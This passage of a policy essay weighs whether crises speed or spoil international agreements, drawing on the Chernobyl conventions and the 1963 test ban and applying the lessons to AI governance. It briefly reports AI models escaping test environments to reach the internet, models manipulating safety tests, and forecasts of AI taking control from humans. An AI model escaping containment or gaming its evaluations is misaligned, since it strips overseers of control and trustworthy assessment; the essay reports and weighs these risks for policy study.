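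The two world wars are strong examples. The others are weaker because the response came so late. The atomic agency dates from 1957, twelve years after the bombs, and governments did not sign the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical weapons until 1925. If a crisis can take a decade or more to have its effect, almost any institution will have followed one. Chesterman's claim is also about major institutions, and smaller agreements, such as a hotline or a duty to report accidents, may need much less.

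Some lawyers share this sense of urgency but want governments to act before a catastrophe. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed because of warnings from the heads of technology companies. In September 2025, a group of former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI researchers had already called for binding international "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Fast Company's *Global leaders call for urgent AI regulations establishing red lines* (2025). A year later, Chesterman still considered the absence of red lines the main gap in global AI governance.

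An accident can also be too small or too remote to prompt action. In 2026 several companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, which appears in Russian in Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, argues that these incidents will probably not create lasting political pressure, because they are far from most people's experience and have not caused large-scale harm. But it also argues that the world cannot wait for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima. McGuire also opposes waiting, because it would mean gambling on a disaster bad enough to change China's mind. He would rather tighten export controls until China has more reason to negotiate.

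### Agreements without a shock, and shocks without an agreement

The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro is evidence against the view that only crises work. It drew 178 countries and more than 100 heads of state or government, and led to conventions on climate change, biological diversity and desertification. Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, finds no shock that explains the timing. Most of the problems had been developing for at least a decade, and the main institutional solutions had been prominent for at least five years. The summit was held in 1992 chiefly because that was twenty years after the first big UN environment conference, in Stockholm.

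Manulak explains this as a problem of coordination. Rewriting international rules takes a lot of diplomatic and analytical work, and a government will not do it unless it expects others to do so at the same time. A crisis gives governments a common moment to start, but so does a prominent anniversary. More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two periods of about two years each, in the early 1970s and the early 1990s.

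Rio may be weak evidence that governments can act without a crisis. The Cold War had just ended, a different kind of shock that may have made governments more willing to cooperate. The climate convention also set no binding limits on emissions, so governments did not have to overcome opposition from the industries that such limits would have hurt most. Perhaps governments can agree in calm times on texts that require little of them, but need a crisis to go further.

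The ozone treaties fit that pattern. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention on protecting the ozone layer that required no cuts in the chemicals damaging it. Two months later British scientists reported a "hole" in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which did require cuts, followed in September 1987. But governments acted on a scientific discovery, without waiting for a visible disaster.

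American banking law gives a rough idea of how much crises help. Romano found that Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often during and just after crises as at other times. If Congress could act only in crises, it would have passed almost none in calm years. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* likewise finds that a wide range of events leads to major financial laws. It puts more weight on a single political entrepreneur who builds a temporary coalition, which may fall apart while Congress is still debating the bill. Securities law fits Coffee's view better, since Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge found that crises explained it very well. Even there, a crisis may be needed only for laws that a strong industry opposes.

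Crises do not always lead to binding agreements or major reforms. In the summer of 1933, during the Great Depression, more than sixty countries met in London to revive world trade and steady their currencies, but they failed to agree after Franklin Roosevelt rejected the currency plan. Chernobyl led to two conventions in five months, but after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, a Swiss proposal to add stricter design standards to the Convention on Nuclear Safety led only to a non-binding declaration in 2015. Manulak cites the first two years of COVID-19, when rivalry between the United States and China badly hampered the WHO, the G20 and the UN Security Council, and no large institutional reform followed.

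The evidence therefore supports the claim that crises help governments reach agreement, but not that they are necessary. This affects how bad an agreement a government should accept. If agreement were possible only in a crisis, a government that refused a flawed text would have to wait for another disaster, so it would do better to sign almost anything that did no active harm. If agreement is merely less likely in calm years, refusing is less risky. American banking reform was about half as frequent in calm years, but a treaty between rival powers is harder to get than a banking law, and its chances may fall much further once the fear has gone.

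## The view that preparation matters more than speed, and where the three views part

Romano and Coffee disagree about what Congress does in the months after a crash. On a third view, a fast agreement is about as good as the work that officials and experts did on the problem in the years before the crisis. If this view is right, a government that fears bad agreements should use calm years to write drafts and build whatever the drafts will need. The two conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident are probably the best evidence for this view, although the preparation also caused a fault in one of them.

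### Two treaties in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, while fallout spread across Europe. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts to draft two agreements, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping a country after an accident. Experts from 62 countries began work in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The negotiations took less than four weeks and ended sixteen weeks after the accident. On 26 September, 94 government delegations adopted the conventions without a vote, and 50 countries signed immediately, according to the Los Angeles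 Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

They could work this fast because they had earlier work to build on. The United States had made a proposal on the subject in 1981. GAO (1985), the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that in a 1982 survey by the IAEA, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help after a major radiation accident. The IAEA then brought experts together to write two sets of recommendations. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (IAEA, 1984) dealt with help, and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (IAEA, 1985) dealt with warnings.

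The conventions borrowed heavily from both sets of guidelines. The 1984 guidelines and the assistance convention both cover who directs a foreign rescue team, who pays, who is liable for damage, what legal immunity the rescuers have and how to settle disputes. Both give the country that asks for help overall control on its territory, while a designated leader keeps immediate charge of the visiting team. Under the 1985 guidelines, an accident was reportable if radioactive material might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", and the notification convention uses the same phrase. Its list of facts that a country must report, such as the time of the accident, the nature of the release, the weather and any protective measures, is also close to the earlier list.

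But the guidelines were not binding. The Soviet Union had helped write the 1985 set, yet it kept silent for almost three days after the Chernobyl accident the following year. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the agency's director general, what difference a convention would have made, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation." The American expert in Vienna said that countries had become ready to adopt such conventions only in the previous few months. This part of the story supports Coffee and Kingdon, since governments might not have accepted the drafts as law without the shock of Chernobyl.

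### What the conventions require and what they leave out

The notification convention covers accidents at civilian and military reactors, at fuel plants and at waste stores, as well as accidents with radioactive material in transport, medicine, industry and space. A country that has such an accident must "forthwith" tell the agency and any country that the release may affect, and send further information as it becomes available. Each party must also name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

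The assistance convention is less demanding. A country may ask any other party for help, and the other party must reply promptly but can refuse. The country that asks normally pays, and it protects the helpers from arrest and lawsuits, although parties can opt out of some of these provisions. Governments also agree to tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could lend.

The largest gap concerns accidents with nuclear weapons. Seven delegations, including India, France and Japan, wanted a duty to report every nuclear accident that could affect another country. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons on national security grounds. He also argued that such accidents were too minor a danger to include. India's expert replied that if they were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.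 The compromise article said that countries "may" report other accidents, and the five nuclear powers then pledged to do so voluntarily. India joined the consensus but complained of "congenital defects".

Haste does not seem to explain this gap. The negotiators argued over it for four weeks, and Iran's expert said that two countries had blocked a wider duty. If anything, the pressure after Chernobyl slightly improved the text. The American expert said his government had compromised because the public urgently wanted the conventions and refusing would have been irresponsible.

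The test for when to send a warning is another weakness. The Dutch expert pointed out that the country that has the accident is the first to judge whether it could matter to other countries. Switzerland's expert added that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation standards very differently after Chernobyl. Austria, Italy and Switzerland therefore proposed a simpler rule, requiring a country to warn others whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. Some experts objected that this went beyond what the agency's board had asked for, and the proposal failed.

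The difference would have mattered in April 1986. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in September, said the delay occurred because the scale of the accident had not been understood and nobody had realised that contamination would cross the border. A government that made the same mistake today could argue that it had kept to the convention. Under the Austrian, Italian and Swiss rule, the Soviet Union would have had to warn other countries by 27 April at the latest, when it evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat, more than a day before it announced anything.

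The experts also left out compensation, a problem they had noticed but put off. Luxembourg had no reactors but had a large French plant near its border. Its expert objected that a state could cause an accident, help a neighbour deal with the fallout and then bill the neighbour for that help. He doubted that Luxembourg would sign the assistance convention.

The conventions have lasted. The first has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The IAEA's *Nuclear safety conventions* describes the two as the basis of the international system for nuclear emergencies. Brazil received foreign help under the assistance convention in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine.

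The record on warnings is less reassuring. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no government reported an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so it is debatable whether the convention required a warning. A rule based on emergency measures might not have settled the case either, because outsiders didn't know what had happened at the source.

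### Drafts that answer an older question

Romano complains that ready-made proposals often address a different problem from the one at hand. This is a serious objection to the third view, because in a crisis people may not have time to notice the difference.

The 1984 guidelines on assistance pass this test fairly easily. Governments had said that they might need help after a major accident, and the guidelines set out how to provide it. The 1985 guidelines on warnings fit less well, because they were written for neighbouring countries with a nuclear plant near the border. Under their practical rule, officials would alert a neighbour if the plant's emergency plan required them to alert authorities outside the site and if its planning zone, the surrounding area where they prepare measures such as evacuation, reached across the border. Such zones usually extend a few tens of kilometres at most.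 Chernobyl, the site of the accident that made the guidelines famous, was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country, so the rule would not have required a warning.

The negotiators in Vienna saw that fallout could travel much further, and they extended the duty to any country that an accident might affect. They dropped the practical rule, which no longer made sense, but kept the general phrase about "radiological safety significance". The phrase had done little harm alongside a more definite rule, but the convention relied on it alone. The vagueness therefore began in a text that experts had written two years before the accident, with no emergency to hurry them. Haste did not create it, though a longer negotiation in 1986 might have fixed it.

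Useful material can also disappear when negotiators adapt a ready draft. The 1985 guidelines recommended that neighbours plan together, hold joint exercises and compare their methods of measuring radiation. Iran's expert proposed that the convention mention advance planning and offered to delete the word "emergency" from his proposal, but the American expert still objected. The final text only invites countries to consider making further arrangements with one another.

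The most useful check on a draft written before a crisis may be to ask what it would have required people to do differently in that crisis. A draft whose backers were only waiting for a chance to pass it will often fail. Britain's power to detain foreign terrorism suspects, for instance, did not cover British ones. The check can mislead, because the next crisis may differ from the last, but officials can do it in a few days.

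It also helps to know who wrote the draft and whether the people it would restrain took part. Soviet experts helped to write the guidelines on warnings, so a government that would have to obey them had already scrutinized the text to some extent before it reached Vienna. The governance rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, came from campaigners, though a campaigner's old proposal can still be right. People could apply the same checks to the draft AI treaties that researchers such as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have published.

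### Preparing for an emergency agreement on AI

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, physicists who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, expect an emergency agreement between the United States and China. In October 2026 they described a possible "AI Chernobyl" to Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate series on AI risk. In their example, an AI system cuts power to 93 million people for a month, two million die, and President Trump then negotiates directly with President Xi. The Americans would need to be sure that China had stopped, and Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify this with confidence does not yet exist. The brothers want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement before such a meeting.

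Developing ways to check compliance is a different kind of preparation from writing a draft. The Chernobyl negotiators did not have to invent a way to detect fallout, because monitoring stations in other countries could already measure it. An AI company, however, might continue a forbidden training run without releasing anything that a foreign government could detect. If the Harris brothers are right, two leaders could agree on excellent wording in a weekend and still be unable to tell whether the other side had obeyed. Writing the text in advance would not solve that, because engineers would still need to develop and test monitoring equipment, and both governments would have to let it in.

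Jeremie Harris also calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to approve it. This may be too pessimistic after a disaster on the scale he describes. The Senate approved the nuclear test ban within two months of its signature, after a crisis that had killed very few people. A president can make a political commitment without the Senate, but a successor can drop it just as easily, so avoiding the Senate might sacrifice some durability for speed.

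Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs of danger. These might include AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research on their own, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual growth in the computing power a developer uses. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was arriving faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the better choice.

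Wagman's proposal avoids one problem with waiting for an accident, because governments would have decided what to do while they could still think calmly. But it could easily repeat the mistake in the notification convention. "Faster than safeguards can keep up" is a matter of judgement, like "radiological safety significance", and the country with the most advanced system would probably judge first. Most of her signs are also visible mainly to the developer, although computing power is a partial exception because large data centres are hard to hide. To work in an emergency, her list would need numbers, a named body to measure them and a rule for disputes.

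Neither the United States nor China is well equipped to do this yet. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both need institutions that can define thresholds, evaluate AI systems and speak with authority. The American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete, and China has no single body with a clear mandate to assess the risks of its most advanced models. In 1986, by contrast, the IAEA already had a secretariat to write first drafts and a list of contacts in each country.

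Paul Christiano thinks there may not be enough time to prepare at the present pace. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures in November 2026. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years, with some of that risk in the next six to twelve months. He puts the chance at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he says no model or set of past cases can give a reliable figure. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security, institutions and risk management that would let them stop later, when it matters most.

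Others want to plan the slowdown without necessarily starting it. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, recommends working out the details now so that a plan is ready when politicians are willing to use it. Christiano's proposal is more demanding because it asks for restraint before a crisis, and Coffee thinks it usually takes a crisis to get restraint. But if Christiano is right about the timing, a plan that takes five years to finish will be too late.

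### Signing now or waiting

A simple comparison helps to locate the disagreement among the three views. Suppose that governments can sign a flawed text today or refuse it and wait for a sound one. Four quantities matter:

- f is the share of full protection that the flawed text gives;
- r is the chance that governments later repair it;
- q is the chance that waiting produces a sound text;
- w is the share of the benefit still left by the time the sound text arrives.

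The flawed text provides f from the start. Repair would add the missing protection, 1 − f, and has a chance r of happening. Waiting is worth the chance of success multiplied by what is left to gain. Signing is therefore better if

f + r(1 − f) > q × w.

In an invented case, the flawed text gives 30 per cent of full protection (f = 0.3) and has a one in five chance of repair (r = 0.2). Waiting has an even chance of producing a sound text (q = 0.5), but only 60 per cent of the benefit will remain by then (w = 0.6). Governments should sign, because signing is worth 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. With the other numbers unchanged, they should refuse only if the chance of a sound text later is above about 73 per cent.

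Now suppose the text gives people false assurance, so they take more risks than they would without it. Let f be −0.1, and let r be 0.1 because governments that think they are safe have little reason to repair anything. Signing is then worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1, or 0.01, against the same 0.30 for waiting. These numbers are also invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI.

In effect, Romano argues that f is low and r is lower still, because Congress rarely corrects its mistakes. Coffee thinks q is low, because the industry regains its power when the public loses interest. People who emphasise preparation reply that earlier work can raise f. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the first example, signing would be worth 0.68. Christiano's forecast is mostly about w, which could fall close to zero within a few years. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI treaty, so they think f is negative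 however long the negotiations last. The Harris brothers' warning about verification partly supports that fear, but they treat verification as a problem that engineers might solve.

The formula leaves out several things, including the time that repair takes. It treats a repaired text as fully protective from the day of signature. If the repair in the false-assurance example came only when 60 per cent of the benefit was left, signing would be worth about −0.03, slightly worse than having no agreement. In 1986 the Vienna negotiators called for standard definitions as a high priority, but the notification convention still uses the phrase that worried them.

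The formula also treats signing and waiting as separate choices, but governments can sign a modest text and go on negotiating, as they did after the first ozone convention. A poor text may also lower q if politicians take credit for it and turn to other issues, and that loss should count against signing. The chance of a sound agreement after a delay also depends on how governments use the time. A government that spends two years testing ways to monitor data centres has a much better chance than one that just waits for the next accident.

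## Did haste leave underground tests out of the 1963 test ban?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was negotiated in ten days, but haste does not seem to be why it left out underground tests. The idea of exempting them was already four years old when the negotiators met in Moscow, and it came from a dispute about detection and inspections that diplomats had failed to settle since 1958. Under the exemption, the United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests.

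### Why underground tests were harder to ban

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide because distant instruments pick up the sound waves and aircraft can collect the radioactive particles. A well-contained underground explosion releases almost nothing into the air, so foreign governments have to rely mainly on ground vibrations to detect it. In the 1950s seismologists could not reliably tell a small explosion from a small earthquake.

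The Soviet government at first denied that detecting tests was a problem. In 1956 its premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told President Eisenhower that no country could set off a nuclear bomb without others recording it, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Eisenhower disagreed, and in the summer of 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study the question. Their report proposed about 170 monitoring posts on land, which would detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The scientists accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site, but they did not settle who would order visits or staff the posts.

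The three nuclear powers began treaty talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all had stopped testing within days. The scientific agreement then broke down when new American data suggested that explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes. The second finding was wrong because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. Soviet scientists objected, but the American work was so secret that the error took years to find.

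A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then worked out that a government could muffle an explosion by setting it off in an enormous cavern. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a 100-kiloton test might look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavern of about a million cubic metres, which one adviser thought almost impossible to dig. Eisenhower nevertheless concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

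### A limited ban on offer from 1959

In January 1959 John McCone, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, had suggested that the United States ban atmospheric tests and allow underground ones until somebody solved the problem of verification. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought this politically impossible. By April, however, the Geneva talks were stuck on a Soviet demand for a veto over inspections, and Eisenhower offered something close to McCone's plan: a ban on atmospheric tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, with later talks to widen it.

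In March the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already warned the Americans that allowing any tests could leave a loophole for countries that wanted their own bomb. Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's offer of a partial ban and insisted on a full one.

In early 1960 the two sides came closer to a broader agreement. It would have banned all tests except underground explosions below seismic magnitude 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. The parties would have temporarily suspended these smaller tests while their scientists worked on detection. The leaders still had to settle the length of the suspension and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the crisis that followed ended both the summit and the agreement they had nearly reached.

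The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Two days later President Kennedy and Macmillan offered an atmospheric ban that each country would monitor with its own instruments, and Khrushchev refused again. On 27 August 1962 the Western governments presented two complete drafts, one banning all tests and requiring inspections, the other banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviet delegation rejected the first because of the inspections and the second because it allowed testing to continue. Officials in Washington had been calling an atmospheric ban their "fall-back position". The Cuban missile crisis began seven weeks after the two drafts were presented.

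### Seven inspections or three

The crisis made both leaders keener on a treaty, but they tried for a comprehensive ban before turning to the limited draft. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted inspections in principle and offered two or three a year on Soviet territory. He apparently believed, wrongly, that the Americans had hinted this would be enough. The Americans wanted eight to ten. Kennedy later came down to seven and, according to Burr and Montford, had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he would not offer any more.

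Rough arithmetic suggests why American officials cared about the difference between seven and three inspections a year. In 1960 they had wanted to inspect 20 per cent of the unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75, or about 20 a year, which implies some 100 such events a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among those 100 events and inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty inspections would have had about a two in three chance of reaching at least one test, compared with about three in ten for seven inspections and one in seven for three.

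In practice, inspectors could have used intelligence from spies and satellites to pick suspicious places rather than choosing at random, though they might still have reached the right place and found nothing. By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had also shown that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for tests than the Air Force had claimed, so a small number of inspections would have covered a larger share of the suspicious events. The dispute had also become partly political. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his colleagues' goodwill by agreeing to three inspections. Kennedy faced a hostile military and Senate conservatives who wanted verification with no gaps.

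Khrushchev also thought inspectors would be spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He had some reason for suspicion, because Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country.

A compromise on five inspections might not have been enough. The Soviet Union had also offered only three automatic seismic stations, while the United States wanted eight to ten, and the two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would work once they arrived. *Nuclear Test Bans*, a National Academies history by American scientific advisers, finds it difficult to judge whether a political decision on the numbers would have settled these details.

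### Ten days in Moscow

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and called for a ban on all but underground tests. He had rejected almost the same ban the previous August. The missile crisis probably helped to change his mind, but the CIA thought he also hoped a treaty would discourage other countries from building bombs, isolate China, with which he was quarrelling, and ease tensions in Europe enough for him to cut military spending.

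The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, had instructions to seek a full ban first and then a limited one. On 15 July he and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, offered safeguards against spying. Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising not to eat mice, and the subject was closed on the first day. The rest of the talks dealt with other matters, including a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact, which the Western side put off. The Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions in return for a way to amend the treaty and a right to withdraw. They needed the withdrawal right to win over the Senate.

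This record suggests that haste was not the main reason the treaty left out underground tests. The negotiators knew about the gap, had argued for years over ways to close it, and met a firm refusal when they tried again. Ten more weeks in Moscow would probably not have changed Khrushchev's mind about inspectors. Unlike in August 1962, however, he would now accept a draft that the West had already written.

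### The rule on radioactive debris

Haste may have done more harm to the treaty's less famous rule on radioactive debris. Article I bans explosions in the other three environments. It also bans an explosion underground, or anywhere else, if it causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. An underground test is therefore legal if the debris stays inside the country. The article does not define debris or set a minimum amount.

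Underground tests sometimes leak, which engineers call venting. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that some American officials knew in 1963 that this would be a problem, but that the governments did not discuss what the wording meant before they signed. The Soviet Union later argued that the rule covered only particles, while the United States thought it covered gases as well.

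The first dispute came in January 1965, when the US Air Force collected debris in the Far East from a Soviet test. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in effect denied that any debris had crossed the Soviet border. In October 1966, a Soviet test of about 1.2 megatons leaked radioactive material. When American diplomats proposed talks on how to interpret the treaty, Dobrynin said his government would consider the proposal, but he asked them to stop raising such incidents because someone could use the incidents to undermine the treaty. It is unclear whether the talks took place.

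American tests leaked too. On 18 December 1970 the Baneberry test in Nevada sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air. Radiation reached a camp where hundreds of people worked, and Canada detected particles on its side of the border. The United States stopped underground testing for six months and improved its containment methods. Soviet tests continued to leak.

Both governments preferred to keep these arguments quiet. In December 1971 a State Department official told a British diplomat that there had been six radioactive leaks from Soviet tests in the past year, and that Washington wanted to remind Moscow of the "existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". The archive's editors think he may have meant a habit that suited both sides rather than an explicit deal. The US government did not acknowledge its secret protests until May 1986, around the time of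 the Chernobyl accident.

The monitoring had worked, since each side could detect the other's leaks. The treaty's weakness was that it had no procedure for settling disputes or responding to breaches. Haste could plausibly explain why it neither defined debris nor limited the amount, since negotiating those terms might have taken a few more weeks. But both governments wanted to keep testing, and a strict limit would have constrained them. They had more than twenty years after signing to clarify the rule and chose not to.

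### What happened to testing

The yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), added together, show how completely the two countries moved their tests underground. The atmospheric totals include a few underwater tests.

| Tests | 1945–1962 | 1963 | 1964 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, atmospheric | 213 | 4 | 0 |
| United States, underground | 89 | 43 | 683 |
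| Soviet Union, atmospheric | 219 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union, underground | 2 | 0 | 494 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more than twice as many nuclear tests after 1963 as before. The United States was better prepared to test only underground, having already exploded 57 devices that way in 1962. The Soviet Union had almost no experience of underground testing, but it averaged about 18 tests a year from 1964 until it stopped in 1990.

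The treaty did much better on fallout. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) reports that fallout in the states downwind of the American test sites began to approach natural levels after the treaty took effect. The UN estimates that the average yearly radiation dose from fallout worldwide peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and fell to about 0.005 millisieverts by the end of the century. Some of this decline would have happened without the treaty, because the two powers had run exceptionally large test series in 1961 and 1962 and would probably not have kept up that pace.

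France and China refused to sign. After 1963 France carried out 46 atmospheric tests, the last in 1974, and China carried out 23, the last in 1980. These tests added to the fallout, but on a much smaller scale. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts the explosive power of all French and Chinese atmospheric tests at about 32 megatons, compared with 247 for the Soviet Union alone. The treaty bound the countries that mattered most for fallout, but it did not stop China from becoming a nuclear power. Preventing that had been one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a ban.

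The treaty did little to slow weapons development, as the State Department has conceded. Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* lists Soviet explosions totalling about 21 megatons in 1971–75, all underground. That is close to the 24 megatons of 1956–60, when most Soviet tests were in the atmosphere. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the great majority of nuclear weapon tests served to develop weapons or study their effects.

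American politics made a large underground programme almost certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty in the Senate only after Kennedy promised to keep testing underground, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve the detection of foreign tests. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the readiness programme in 1993.

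### Eleven years to a limit, thirty-three to a full ban

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit underground tests in 1974, and they did so in a hurry. President Nixon had a summit in Moscow that summer, talks on limiting missiles were going slowly, and the Watergate scandal was destroying his presidency. After he and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, rejected a Soviet proposal for a full ban, the Soviet Union suggested limiting the size of underground tests. At the summit Nixon mentioned a limit of 100 kilotons. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted as much as 200, and the two governments settled on 150, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

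The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. They had no time to work out rules for peaceful explosions, so they left those to a second treaty, which took another 18 months of intense negotiation. Both countries said in the 1970s that they would respect the limit, but neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, after they had agreed on stricter ways to measure explosions.

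Supporters hoped to lower the limit gradually to zero. Critics replied that 150 kilotons was too high to be meaningful and that a limit written into a treaty would be hard to remove. The treaty seems to have ended the very largest tests. Atomic Archive gives the largest Soviet explosion as 4,000 kilotons in 1971–75 and 180 in 1976–80. It also lists one of 880 kilotons in the early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the limit unless it was a group of peaceful explosions counted together.

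President Carter reopened talks on a full ban in 1977, and negotiators resolved much of the old argument about inspections. The two governments, which had quarreled in 1963 over whether to allow seven inspections or three, were now prepared to do without a quota. Either side could ask to visit a suspicious site, and the other would have to agree or explain its refusal. The Americans had decided that compulsory inspections were less useful than they had believed, because a government that had cheated would never let the inspectors in. The United States and the Soviet Union would also each accept ten automatic seismic stations on its territory. But the weapons laboratories and senior officers opposed a full ban, Carter gave priority to the missile talks, and hopes for a treaty disappeared after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

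Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, after more than two years of negotiation. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so the treaty confirmed a halt that the two largest testers had already begun. It bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the US Senate voted against it in 1999.

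Thirty years later, the comprehensive test ban treaty is still not in force. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, but nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. The monitoring network is largely built, but The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten its work.

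The 1996 treaty is about the closest thing to a slower agreement on the same problem. It clearly improves on the 1963 treaty in coverage and verification, but only the 1963 treaty is in force. Even without legal force, the 1996 treaty probably strengthened the taboo against testing. Governments have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since its adoption, after more than 2,000 in the previous half-century.

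### A price worth paying, or a lost chance?

One reading of this history, well supported by the documents, is that no treaty was possible without the exemption for underground tests. Western governments had offered a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and American officials had considered its advantages. In July 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy that under an atmospheric ban the United States could go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The military and the Senate would accept this treaty but might well have defeated a full ban. The exemption therefore benefited some of the people whose consent Kennedy needed, as well as being a concession to Khrushchev's fear of spies.

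The other reading is that the treaty reduced fallout so effectively that it removed the pressure for a full ban. The National Academies take this view, noting that there was little serious effort toward one for 14 years. It makes sense, because people had worried more about strontium-90 in children's teeth than about the design of new warheads. Once the visible harm was gone, tests in the Nevada desert rarely made the news unless they leaked radiation, and the two governments tried to keep the leaks quiet.

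The timing supports this reading, but it does not show how much the treaty contributed. American diplomats moved on to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then to missile limits, but they might have done so without the 1963 treaty. The Joint Chiefs opposed a full ban before 1963 and still opposed one in the 1970s. Strong public pressure had also failed to produce a full ban in the nine years between the 1954 fallout accident and the treaty.

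The two readings are compatible, since one explains why the gap was there and the other why it lasted. On balance, Kennedy and Khrushchev seem to have been right to sign rather than hold out for more, even though closing the gap took decades. They would have had little time to negotiate a broader ban. An assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, two days before China exploded its first bomb. Waiting would probably have meant more atmospheric tests and two new leaders who had not led their countries through the missile crisis.

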